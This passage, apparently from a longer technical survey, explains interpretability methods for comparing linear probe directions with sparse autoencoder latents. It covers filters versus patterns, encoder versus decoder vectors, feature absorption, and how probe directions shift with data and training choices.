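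Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 measurement channels, in which a distractor was much stronger than the signal and partly overlapped with it. They measured the correlation between the entries of logistic regression's weight vector and those of the true pattern. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty on the weights, and 0.65 or 0.76 with the two penalties they tried. Patterns computed from the same three weight vectors had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern. All three weight vectors had large weights in a corner of the channel grid where only the distractor was present, and these weights were stable enough across datasets to pass a significance test, so a statistically significant weight doesn't show that a channel contains the signal.

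### Other concepts as noise

In a language model, much of the noise for one concept consists of other concepts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with "cat" and "happy", whose patterns overlap. To detect cats without responding to happiness, the "cat" filter has to be perpendicular to the "happy" pattern, so it can't point in the same direction as the "cat" pattern. In two dimensions, for example, if the two patterns have a cosine of 0.6, the "cat" filter has a cosine of 0.8 with the "cat" pattern.

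The paper proves that a concept's filter and pattern can be almost perpendicular. In its construction, each concept has its own direction. The concept's pattern is that direction plus a multiple of one shared vector, and its filter is the same direction plus the same multiple of a second shared vector. The concept directions and the two shared vectors are all nearly perpendicular to one another. If the multiple is 3, each filter has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own pattern, while the patterns of any two concepts have a cosine of about 0.9. The filters still work because the inner product of a filter with its own pattern is about 1 and with any other pattern about 0.

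This proves that such an arrangement can exist, but gives no reason to expect it in a trained network. The construction also needs long vectors, because if all the filters and patterns had lengths close to 1, each filter would have to lie close to its own pattern.

### Rescaling the signal

A filter can differ from its pattern for reasons other than correlated noise. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer et al., 2022) studies concept activation vectors, the equivalent of probe directions in research on image classifiers. It compares the usual choice, a linear classifier's weights, with the pattern.

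In a toy experiment, activations have two dimensions. The concept adds 1 to the first, and both contain independent noise of equal size, so there are no correlations to exploit. Multiplying every value in the first dimension by 1,000 leaves the true concept direction and the pattern along the first axis, but turns the filter away from that axis.

To see why, suppose that the classifier's weights before rescaling are (1, 0.05). The second weight should be zero, but fitting to a finite sample almost always leaves a small error. The filter's cosine with the true direction is 0.999. Rescaling multiplies the signal by 1,000, so the optimal weights for logistic regression without a penalty become (0.001, 0.05), which give exactly the same predictions. The cosine falls to 0.02 because the weight on the signal has shrunk so much that the unchanged error in the second weight now determines the direction.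 By contrast, the pattern's first entry grows by a factor of 1,000 along with the signal.

A common precaution is to standardise the activations by dividing each dimension by its standard deviation before training. This removes the effect of the rescaling but not of correlations, and in the worked example both dimensions already had the same spread within each class. Whitening also makes the dimensions uncorrelated. The filter and the pattern then coincide, but each new dimension is a mixture of the old ones. In the worked example, whitening by the within-class covariance puts both vectors at about (1, −0.63). *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) points out that, in the same kind of example, the optimal classifier still has a non-zero weight on the second dimension after whitening.

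Pahde and colleagues found a similar difference in real image classifiers. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and changed the parts of artificial birds. They treated the difference between each image's activations with and without the concept as the true direction. At all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, the pattern had a higher cosine with this direction than the classifier's weights did, but the weights better separated images with the concept from those without it. The definitions nearly guarantee the pattern's higher cosine, since the pattern is an average of the same kind of difference. The result matters mainly because it shows that the gap is large enough to notice in trained networks.

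The choice between pattern and filter also affected conclusions about what a model uses. In another toy experiment, a classifier ignored a concept. Moving activations along the pattern correctly left the classifier's output unchanged, but moving them along the filter changed it by an amount that depended on the angle of the noise. Pahde and colleagues think filters may still be better for tasks that depend on detecting the concept.

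### Measurements in language models

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) measures the angle between filters and patterns in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes detect whether an activation helps the model answer a question, rather than an ordinary concept such as a word's first letter.

To obtain the labels, Mehrafarin and Konstas had each model solve a question step by step and recorded its activation at every token of the solution. They then gave the model the same question with an instruction to answer immediately, and replaced the activation at the end of this prompt with one of the recorded activations. They labelled the recorded activation positive if the model then answered correctly, and negative otherwise. On average, 17% of the activations were positive for LLaMA and 28% for Qwen.

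They trained penalized logistic probes on 25 reasoning tasks at three late layers of both LLaMA and Qwen, for a total of 150 probes. At the middle of these layers, the average AUROC on unseen questions was 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen. Control probes, trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position in the solution, reached only 0.55 and 0.53, so the real probes were detecting more than how far the solution had progressed.

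The probes used standardised activations, so Mehrafarin and Konstas converted the weights back to the original units by dividing each by the standard deviation of its dimension. For each probe, they then compared the weight vector, the pattern computed with the covariance formula, and the difference of means.

| Median cosine similarity | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight vector and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
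| Pattern and difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weight vectors, least similar pair of five refits | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Patterns, least similar pair of five refits | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Cosines of 0.30 and 0.23 correspond to angles of 73 and 77 degrees. Both cosines are far above chance, which is about 0.016 in LLaMA's 4,096 dimensions. The pattern and the difference of means agree about as closely as the formulas predict for an optimal filter, even though these were penalised logistic probes on real activations.

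Mehrafarin and Konstas attribute the gap to the probe cancelling shared noise. Unequal scales across dimensions may also contribute, because converting the weights back to the original units shrinks them in dimensions with a large spread, while multiplying by the covariance enlarges the pattern there, much as in the rescaling experiment. The published cosines don't show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

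Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the task's questions each time, so any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions. The least similar pair of weight vectors still typically differed by 33 to 35 degrees, compared with about 8 degrees for the patterns, and the difference of means was as stable as the pattern. These angles are worst cases, so most pairs of weight vectors were closer. Noise in the estimated covariance is one reason the weight vectors were less stable, and the data and training settings can also change a probe's direction.

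Because of these results, Mehrafarin and Konstas used means instead of probe weights to change the models' answers. For each question, they took the mean of its positive activations minus half the mean of its negative ones, and rotated the final activation of the immediate-answer prompt to point in that direction. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for LLaMA and from 52% to 86% for Qwen, above the 69% and 77% they reached by reasoning step by step. However, building each direction required knowing which activations led to the correct answer to that same question. Averaging the directions over all the questions in a task removed the benefit, leaving accuracy at 46% and 50%. Mehrafarin and Konstas didn't test probe weights in this experiment, so it doesn't show how much worse those would have been.

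Because a probe's filter differs from the concept's pattern, a latent can have a low cosine with the probe's weights even when it matches the pattern exactly. If one of these LLaMA probes had the median cosine of 0.30 between its weights and its pattern, a latent vector identical to the pattern would fail a match threshold of 0.5. The same latent would pass easily if the researcher used the difference of means as the probe direction. The figure may well differ for first letters or sentiment, because it depends on how the concept's pattern lies relative to the noise. But Chanin and colleagues measured the cosine of about 0.6 for the "starts with S" latent against probe weights, while Bal measured cosines against differences of means, so their results are not directly comparable.

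## Should the probe be compared with the encoder or the decoder vector?

A probe gives one direction, but each latent has two vectors to compare it with. Published work uses both, often without giving a reason. The choice can determine whether a latent passes a match threshold, and sometimes which latent ranks first.

The encoder vector is the better choice if the aim is to detect the concept, because it does the same job as a probe's weights. The decoder vectors play no part in detection. Replacing them all with random vectors would make the reconstruction useless, but every latent would still fire on the same inputs. For this reason, Bal criticises the common practice of comparing decoder vectors. Their cosines measure the geometry of the reconstruction, while the encoder and the selection step that follows it determine whether a latent ever fires.

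The decoder vector is the better choice for finding out what a latent represents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) treats a latent's firing strength as how much of the latent an input uses, and its decoder vector as what the latent represents. In an SAE that reconstructs well, each model activation is close to a weighted sum of decoder vectors, so a decoder vector should resemble the activation pattern of whatever its latent represents. An encoder vector's direction, by contrast, partly reflects what the latent must not respond to, including the contributions of other latents.

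An SAE's encoder vectors act as filters and its decoder vectors as patterns, which suggests comparing encoder vectors with a probe's weights and decoder vectors with a difference of means. Doumanoglou and colleagues use terms that can be confusing here. They call filters "decoding directions" and patterns "encoding directions", because the network encodes a concept along its pattern and an observer decodes it with a filter. Their decoding directions therefore correspond to the SAE's encoder, and their encoding directions to its decoder.

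### How far apart are the two vectors?

The choice matters because a latent's encoder and decoder vectors can point in quite different directions. In an early open-source SAE for a one-layer language model, the median cosine between the two vectors was 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. The distribution seemed to have two peaks, one near 0.5 and a smaller one near 0.75. Nothing in training prevented the vectors from aligning, so the gap suggests that the SAE reconstructed activations better with them apart.

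When the encoder and decoder vectors are 60 degrees apart, a probe can have a cosine of at most 0.87 with both, and only if it lies halfway between them. A probe whose cosine with the decoder vector is 0.90 could have a cosine anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83 with the encoder vector. A researcher using a match threshold of 0.90 could therefore accept or reject the same latent depending only on which vector they compared with the probe.

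The median of 0.5 comes from a single small SAE, trained on the activity of the model's 2,048 neurons, and may differ for the larger SAEs that researchers now use. It also leaves out the 60% of latents that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all the encoder vectors of these rare latents pointed in nearly the same direction (97.5% had a cosine above 0.95 with the group's mean), while their decoder vectors pointed in many different directions. A second SAE trained from a different random starting point had a similar group, and the two groups' mean encoder directions had a cosine of 0.96.

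For a probe close to that shared direction, an encoder search would return more than half the dictionary in a near tie, while a decoder search would rank the same latents far apart. The near tie would fairly describe what the latents detect, because they often fired together, with 95% of them active on one input. The decoder ranking would suggest differences that didn't appear in their firing.

### A model of absorption

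The two comparisons also give different results for absorption, the reason the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short". Chanin and colleagues use a model of two concepts to explain why training favours absorption. The parent concept, such as "starts with S", has pattern $p_1$, and the child, such as "short", has pattern $p_2$. The patterns have length 1 and are at right angles. The child never occurs without the parent, so an activation contains $p_1$, $p_1 + p_2$ or neither pattern.

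The SAE has one latent for each concept, and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

$$e_1 = p_1 - \delta p_2, \qquad d_1 = p_1$$

$$e_2 = p_2, \qquad d_2 = p_2 + \delta p_1$$

There are no biases. When only the parent concept is present, the parent latent fires at strength 1 and the child latent is silent. When both are present, the parent latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the child latent at 1, so the reconstruction is

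$$(1-\delta)\,p_1 + (p_2 + \delta p_1) = p_1 + p_2$$

This is correct for every value of $\delta$. But the total firing strength on child cases is $2 - \delta$, so a penalty on firing strength pushes $\delta$ towards 1. When $\delta = 1$, the parent latent does not fire if the child is present. The child's decoder vector is longer than 1 in this model, but many SAEs fix decoder vectors at length 1. In those SAEs, the child latent would have to fire at 1.41 under full absorption, so the total would still fall from 2 to 1.41.

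Suppose a probe for the parent concept points along $p_1$. A logistic probe without a weight penalty would learn $p_1$ because that direction separates the two classes by the widest margin. The cosines then follow from the definitions.

| $\delta$ | Parent encoder | Parent decoder | Child encoder | Child decoder | Parent's firing on child cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
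| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

Both comparisons rank the parent latent first throughout. However, the decoder comparison gives it a cosine of 1.00 even when it misses every child case. The encoder comparison gives it a lower cosine, which is a sign of a problem, but gives the child latent a cosine of 0, the same as for an unrelated latent. Under full absorption, the child latent supplies all of the parent's direction on child cases. It also detects the parent concept with perfect precision, because every input on which it fires is an instance of that concept. This connection doesn't affect the encoder cosine, which measures the angle between vectors and not which concepts occur together.

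The decoder comparison shows the child latent's role, but with a threshold of 0.70, it would count a latent for "short" as a match for "starts with S".

The drop in the parent's encoder cosine doesn't show how many cases the latent misses. Between $\delta = 0.9$ and $\delta = 1$ the cosine only falls from 0.74 to 0.71, but the parent latent goes from firing weakly on every child case to firing on none. At $\delta = 1$, the latent's recall and F1 depend on how common the child is, which doesn't affect the cosines. If child cases make up a fifth of the parent's cases, the parent latent has a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. If they make up nine tenths, its recall is 0.1 and its F1 is 0.18.

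Using a difference of means changes these results. If a share $q$ of the positive examples are child cases, the difference of means is $p_1 + q\,p_2$ instead of $p_1$. Under full absorption, the child latent ranks first in both comparisons once $q$ exceeds $\sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 41%. At $q = 50\%$, the decoder cosines are 0.95 for the child latent and 0.89 for the parent. This ranking isn't unreasonable, because the child latent covers more of the concept than the parent latent once $q$ passes 50%.

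Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data, with four concepts whose directions were at right angles, to see whether they would learn this arrangement. When the concepts occurred independently, each latent's encoder and decoder vectors both matched a true direction. When one concept (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the parent latent's encoder vector gained a negative component along the child's direction, and the child latent's decoder vector gained a component along the parent's direction.

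Absorption was partial when the parent concept's strength varied. With both concepts at full strength, the parent latent fired at 0.22, compared with 1.00 when the parent appeared alone. When the parent concept's strength fell to 0.75, the latent stopped firing on child cases. Weaker absorption remained even when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. An SAE that limited the number of active latents instead of penalising their strength showed the same pattern with 12 concepts.

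### Absorption in trained SAEs

In the model, the lower encoder cosine is some sign that a latent misses cases, but this sign may be too weak to notice in a real SAE. Most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B had a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, far below the model's 0.71. One likely reason is that whatever distinguishes "short" from other words takes up much more of the activation than its first letter does.

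Suppose the child's pattern is $m$ times as long as the parent's. To stay silent on child cases, the parent latent now needs only a small negative component along the child's direction:

$$e_1 = p_1 - \frac{1}{m}\,\hat{p}_2$$

Here $\hat{p}_2$ is the child's pattern scaled to length 1. Under full absorption, the cosines with a probe along $p_1$ become

$$\cos(e_1, p_1) = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+m^2}}, \qquad \cos(d_2, p_1) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+m^2}}$$

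If the child's decoder cosine is 0.12, as it is for the "short" latent in the first-letter study, $m$ is about 8 and the parent's encoder cosine is 0.99. Neither the encoder nor the decoder comparison would then visibly show that the "starts with S" latent misses "short". Lowering the encoder cosine to 0.71 would take about 70 such absorbed words, with directions at right angles to one another. These figures are rough, since real probes don't point exactly along the parent's pattern, but they suggest that a high encoder cosine is weak evidence against absorption.

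Zhang and colleagues measured absorption in 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B from SAEBench, a public SAE benchmark. Half used ReLU and half used TopK. They used the same first-letter task with almost 169,000 tokens. For each SAE, they looked at tokens on which a more specific latent fired and the latent for the letter didn't.

In the TopK SAEs with $K$ = 20, the letter latent's encoder output was positive on 85% to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. The encoder vector had responded to the letter, but the latent didn't fire because other latents had larger outputs. With $K$ at 80 or more, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so it was typically far below the cutoff. An encoder cosine can't reveal this kind of failure, because whether a latent fires also depends on all the other latents. In a ReLU SAE, a latent that doesn't fire must have an encoder output of zero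 or less, so its own encoder vector and bias explain why it didn't fire.

They also found that the encoder vectors of the letter latents and the more specific latents were nearly at right angles. The original model predicts a cosine of −0.71 between them under full absorption. With $m$ at about 8, the prediction is −0.12, which is much closer to what they observed.

Real absorption is also less tidy than the model. Of the 7,067 absorbing latents that Zhang and colleagues identified, none fired only within the range of its letter latent, even when they allowed 30% of the absorbing latent's tokens to fall outside that range. About half of the absorbing latents' tokens didn't begin with the letter. One latent, number 2108, responds to "st" anywhere in a token, so it fires on both "stasis" and "isStatic". It absorbed 306 of the 682 S-tokens that the "starts with S" latent missed in one SAE.

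Latent 2108's decoder vector has a cosine of 0.48 with the S probe, compared with 0.12 for the "short" latent. On "stasis", latent 2108 contributes 1.15 times the whole activation's component along the probe direction, so other latents have to cancel the excess or the reconstruction is wrong. A decoder search with a threshold of 0.4 would accept latent 2108 as a "starts with S" latent, although only 56% of the tokens it fires on begin with S.

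### Which vector do studies use?

Chanin and colleagues picked their first-letter latents by the cosine similarity between the probe and each latent's encoder vector. However, according to the captions, their two plots of probe cosines use decoder vectors, including the plot in which the "starts with S" latent stands out. In the plot for an SAE at layer 0, most letters have one or two latents with much higher cosines than the rest, as in the encoder search. Both comparisons probably lead to the same latents for most letters, but the paper doesn't check this letter by letter.

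Zhang and colleagues use the encoder and decoder vectors for different roles. They take the latent whose encoder vector is closest to the probe's weights as the main latent for a letter. They then add up to 10 more from the 20 closest, each only if it raises the combined F1 by more than 0.03. For absorbing latents they use the decoder vector, which must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe. The latent must also contribute at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe direction. This follows from the absorption model, because the main latent has to detect the letter, while an absorbing latent only has to supply the letter's direction.

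Other studies that compare latents with concept directions mostly use decoder vectors. Tiwari and colleagues compared decoder vectors with a probe's direction for true statements, and Liu and colleagues did the same for steering. Bal compared them with differences of means on GPT-2.

Decoder vectors are also common in work that compares latents with each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* uses them partly because they capture a latent's effect on the reconstruction. Zhang and Wang count two latents as redundant when their decoder vectors are almost identical. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses both vectors to look for pairs of opposite latents. Its score for a pair approaches its maximum only when the cosine between the two encoder vectors and the cosine between the two decoder vectors are both near −1.

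Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the best evidence on how often the two comparisons agree. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M. Both SAEs saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors.

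The encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated. Both were generally high for latents that had the same partner in both pairings and usually low for those that had different partners. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, 42% were shared. The share was almost the same when they took each latent's nearest neighbour instead of pairing the latents one-to-one.

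These results suggest that the choice of vector matters less when there is a close match, and that disagreement between the two comparisons is a sign that nothing in the dictionary matches well. They only partly apply to probes, because Paulo and Belrose compared encoders with encoders and decoders with decoders, so any difference between filters and patterns was present on both sides. A probe has only one direction, which may be close to a latent's encoder vector but far from its decoder vector.

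No published study seems to report, across many concepts, how often the latent with the highest encoder cosine differs from the one with the highest decoder cosine. The closest existing comparison covers a single concept.

### One concept ranked three ways

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied how Qwen3-1.7B responds to questions it can't answer. Sometimes it refuses, usually with an opening such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", and sometimes it makes up an answer. A linear probe on the model's activation just before it began to respond distinguished refusals from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.944.

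Kazei then ranked the 32,768 latents of a public SAE in three ways:

- The first ranking scaled the probe direction to the length of a typical activation, ran it through the encoder, and looked at which latents fired. Unlike an encoder cosine, this takes account of the biases and the TopK selection.
- The second used the inner product of each decoder vector with the probe direction.
- The third used the difference in each latent's average firing between refusals and wrong answers, divided by its spread.

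Only one latent, number 2191, was among the top eight in all three rankings. One other, which responds to apologies, was in the top 20 of each. The latents ranked closest to the concept therefore mostly differed between rankings, but this comparison used only one probe and one SAE, so it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

The decoder vector of latent 2191 pushes the model to begin with "As". When Kazei added this vector to the activation for 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the first word changed to a refusal opening for all 30. The probe direction had to be about twice as strong to have a similar effect. With either vector, the change was mostly limited to the opening, and only about 30% of the full responses became refusals.

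Latent 2191 controlled the refusal opening best, but it wasn't the best at detecting refusals by firing alone. It fired on every refusal but also on 49% of the wrong answers, for an F1 of about 0.60. Latent 4314, which seems to track hedging about time, fired on 82% of refusals and 12% of wrong answers, for an F1 of about 0.76. A higher cutoff would probably help latent 2191, since on average it fired almost three times as strongly on refusals as on wrong answers.

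The decoder vector of latent 2191 had a cosine of only 0.16 with the probe, or 0.25 with a version of the probe trained only on questions about events after the model's training data ended. Both values are well above the chance level of about 0.02 but would fall below almost any match threshold. The decoder vector's cosine with a difference of means was also at most 0.27, so using that instead of the probe would not have helped much.

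Some of the gap comes from the set-up. Kazei reduced the activations to 16 dimensions before training the probe, which limited the probe's cosine with the decoder vector to at most 0.37. The probe also used activations from after the model's final normalisation, while the SAE used activations from before it, so the two vectors belong to differently scaled spaces. The SAE's developers had trained it on the base model, not the version Kazei studied, and it reconstructed only half of the variance. To interpret a cosine between a latent and a probe, a researcher should take both from the same model and the same point in it.

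### Choosing the pair of vectors

With two kinds of probe direction and two vectors per latent, there are four possible comparisons. Each one answers a different question.

| | Probe weights | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| **Encoder vector** | Does the latent read the activation in the same way as the probe? | How much does the latent's encoder output rise, on average, when the concept is present? |
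| **Decoder vector** | How much does the latent's contribution raise the probe's score? | Does the latent write the change that comes with the concept? |

For detection, it is natural to compare the probe's weights with the encoder vector, because both are filters. Even a good latent should have a cosine below 1, because researchers fit the probe to cancel the noise in one labelled dataset, while the encoder vector has to work on the varied text used to train the SAE, alongside thousands of other latents. Checking whether the latent fires is particularly important in a TopK SAE.

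For studying how a model represents a concept, the natural comparison is between the decoder vector and the difference of means, because both are patterns. This comparison shows whether a latent adds to an activation roughly what the concept adds, but not whether it does so every time the concept is present.

The two mixed comparisons are also meaningful when made with inner products. The inner product of an encoder vector with the difference of means equals the difference between the latent's average encoder outputs on positive and negative examples, before the nonlinear function. The inner product of a decoder vector with the probe's weights is how much each unit of the latent's activation raises the probe's score. This is why the absorption tests use decoder vectors with a probe's weights and multiply by the latent's activation.

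A mixed cosine is harder to interpret, because even a perfect latent may not score close to 1. For the LLaMA reasoning probes, a perfect latent would typically score only about 0.30. A low mixed cosine is therefore poor evidence that a concept is missing from the dictionary.

For steering, the probe should be compared with the decoder vector, because that is the vector researchers add to the activation. Steering can work even if the latent never fires on the concept. In five of the pairs of opposite features in Bal's toy network, removing the shared latent had no effect on the feature for which it never fired, but moving the activation along the latent's decoder vector, with the appropriate sign, changed that feature selectively. The latent can therefore be used to steer that feature, although it can't be used to monitor it. A decoder vector can also steer well despite a low cosine with the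 probe, as latent 2191's does, so the cosine can suggest candidates for steering but can't replace testing them.

The choice doesn't matter when the two vectors are the same, as in the Othello SAE, which has tied weights. Tied weights also rule out the exact form of absorption in Chanin and colleagues' model. For a ReLU latent to fire on $p_1$ but not on $p_1 + p_2$, its encoder vector must have a negative component along $p_2$. If the decoder uses the same vector, the latent also subtracts some of $p_2$ from the reconstruction when only $p_1$ is present, which makes the reconstruction worse. But a tied vector has to serve as both filter and pattern, and it can't be the best choice for both when concepts overlap or their noise is correlated.

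When the weights are not tied, choosing the encoder or the decoder vector often has little effect on the ranking if one latent is far ahead of the others, as in the first-letter study. The choice can still change the cosine enough to affect whether the latent passes a threshold. Computing both cosines takes little extra work. If the two searches return different latents, a researcher can test both latents on labelled examples to see which fires on the concept and which only contributes to its direction.

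## How much does the probe direction depend on data and training choices?

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten linear probes to detect toxic text at the same layer of the same language model. The average cosine similarity between two probes was only 0.25. If an SAE latent had the same direction as one of the probes, its cosine similarity with any of the other nine would typically be about 0.25, too low to count as a match at a threshold of 0.5.

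Wehner and Fritz trained probes that differed only in their training examples. They had Gemma-3-1B reply to toxic online comments, averaged the activations over each reply, and used a separate classifier to label the reply as toxic or not. They then fitted each probe by penalised logistic regression on its own 500 replies. The cosines between pairs of probes ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33. Despite these low cosines, probes from the study detected toxic replies well, with AUROCs of about 0.96 to 0.97 even after ordinary fine-tuning had changed the model.

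### Different weights, same predictions

Some changes to a probe's weights don't affect its predictions at all. The Othello probes had three weight vectors for each square, one for each state, and turned the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Leaving out the biases, this is

$$P(\text{state } k) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot a}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot a}}$$

Adding the same vector $x$ to all three weight vectors multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{x \cdot a}$, so the probabilities don't change. The direction of any one weight vector is therefore arbitrary. For example, adding $x = (0, 3)$ to a weight vector of $(1, 0)$ gives $(1, 3)$, which lowers its cosine with a latent along $(1, 0)$ from 1 to 0.32.

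Only the differences between the three weight vectors affect the predictions, so the Othello experiment used each state's weight vector minus the average of the other two. Different sets of weights can therefore give the same predictions. An L2 penalty, which is proportional to the squared length of the weights, also removes this ambiguity, because among those sets the penalty is smallest for the one whose three vectors add up to zero.

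A probe with a single weight vector has a similar problem when it has fewer training examples than dimensions. Some directions are then at right angles to every training activation. Adding a vector $u$ along one of them changes none of the training scores, though it can change the scores of new activations. If $u$ is at right angles to $w$ and just as long, the cosine between the old and new weights is

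$$\cos(w, w+u) = \frac{\lVert w \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert w \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

Gemma-3-1B's activations have more than 1,000 dimensions, so 500 examples leave over half of them free in this way. An L2 penalty sets $u$ to zero, because $u$ makes the weight vector longer without improving the fit. Plain gradient descent without a penalty keeps whatever component the random starting weights had in those directions. Even with a penalty, the weight vector is a combination of the training activations, so it depends on which 500 replies were used.

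### The strength of the penalty

With fewer examples than dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two classes perfectly. Logistic regression without a penalty then has no best solution, as *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) explains, because longer weights always fit the training labels a little better. With an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the probe minimises

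$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot a_i + \beta)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w = \frac{1}{2\lambda N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, y_i\, a_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the probability that the probe assigns to the wrong label for example $i$. So the probe direction is a weighted sum of the positive examples minus a weighted sum of the negative ones. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) uses a sum of the same form to study how the direction changes as the penalty weakens.

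A strong penalty keeps $w$ close to zero, so the probe assigns nearly the same probability to every example. If the classes are balanced, every $r_i$ is then about one half, and $w$ points along the difference of means. It also points in this direction for unbalanced classes if the penalty doesn't apply to the bias. With a weak penalty and separable classes, the probe assigns most examples a probability close to 0 or 1, and the few examples closest to the boundary dominate the sum. As the penalty goes to zero, $w$ approaches the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes.

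For example, take two positive examples at (1, 0) and (1, 4) and two negative ones at (−1, 0) and (−1, −4). The class means are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so a strongly penalised probe points along (1, 2). The widest gap between the classes is along (1, 0). Both directions separate the classes, but their cosine similarity is only 0.45. Researchers often take the penalty strength from earlier work. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses $\lambda = 10$ to match the settings of an earlier deception study.

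With a penalty, the probe direction also depends on whether researchers standardise the activations. Without one, training on standardised activations and converting the weights back gives the same probe as training on the raw activations, provided the best solution is unique. With a strong penalty, each standardised weight is proportional to $\delta_j / s_j$, where $\delta_j$ is the difference of means in dimension $j$ and $s_j$ is the standard deviation, and converting back divides by $s_j$ again. If the difference of means is (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 3, the probe points along (1, 1) without standardisation and (1, 1/9) with it, a cosine of 0.78. A researcher who forgets to convert back gets (1, 1/3), which is in different units from the SAE's vectors unless the SAE used the same scaling.

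Stopping training too early can also make the direction look less certain than it is. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) fitted a direction to predict the preferences of 941 users. After 1,500 training steps, ten runs with different random seeds had an average cosine of 0.82 with one another, as if there were several distinct solutions. After 10,000 steps, the average was 0.9999. Test accuracy rose only from 68.0% to 68.1%, so someone checking only accuracy would have had almost no sign that the shorter runs were unfinished.

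### Different samples of the same data

Even fully trained probes with identical settings can differ if they are trained on different examples. In the preference study, probes trained on separate halves of the users had directions with an average cosine of only 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees. But their scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and their accuracies were within 0.002 of each other.

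This is possible because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports an effective dimensionality below 100 for its data, in a space of 8,192 dimensions. A probe's weights along the thousands of low-variance directions hardly affect its scores, but they count as much as any other weights in its cosine similarity with another probe. Noise in these weights probably explains much of the disagreement between the toxicity probes. Wehner and Fritz also suggest that training may have reached different local minima, but penalised logistic regression has only one minimum for a given dataset.

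Training on more examples makes the probe direction less noisy. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) studies logistic probes that separate a fixed set of concept examples from $N$ randomly drawn ones. It proves that, under mild conditions, the variance of the probe's weights falls in proportion to $1/N$ when $N$ is large, and reports roughly the same in experiments on images, text and tables. The results for differences of means are similar.

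Suppose each probe is a shared vector plus independent noise, whose squared length is $v$ times that of the shared vector. The cosine between two probes is then about $1/(1+v)$. A cosine of 0.25 means that $v$ is 3, and raising it to 0.90 requires $v$ to be 1/9, 27 times smaller. If $v$ fell as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, each toxicity probe would need about 13,500 examples instead of 500. This is only a rough estimate, because $1/N$ scaling assumes a large sample, and 500 examples is small for over 1,000 dimensions.

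Wenkmann and Garreau's result also leaves out noise from the choice of positive examples, because only the random examples vary. They note that a typical concept in Broden, a widely used image dataset, has about 50 positive examples. Adding more random images makes the direction converge, but the direction it converges to still depends on those 50.

The difference of means is usually more stable than a probe's weights. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, using four language models and pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They repeatedly divided 15 topics into two groups, computed a sentiment direction from each group, and took the cosine between the two directions. At the last token of each message, the average cosine between differences of means was 0.74 to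 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. Logistic weights agreed less well than differences of means in all 23 combinations of model, language and token method that they could compare, and the confidence interval for the gap excluded zero in 17 of them.

In the Yoruba case with a cosine of 0.10, a logistic probe still classified 62.5% of messages correctly. That is better than chance but far from reliable, so a weak signal may explain part of the instability. Each group also had only about 30 pairs of messages, fewer than most researchers would use to train a probe.

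### Which examples stand for the concept

A larger sample can't help if the positive examples differ from the negative ones in more than the concept. Suppose that the concept has pattern $p$, and that another concept has a pattern $q$ of the same length, at right angles to $p$. If the other concept is present in a share $r_+$ of the positive examples and $r_-$ of the negative ones, the difference of means is

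$$\delta = p + (r_+ - r_-)\, q$$

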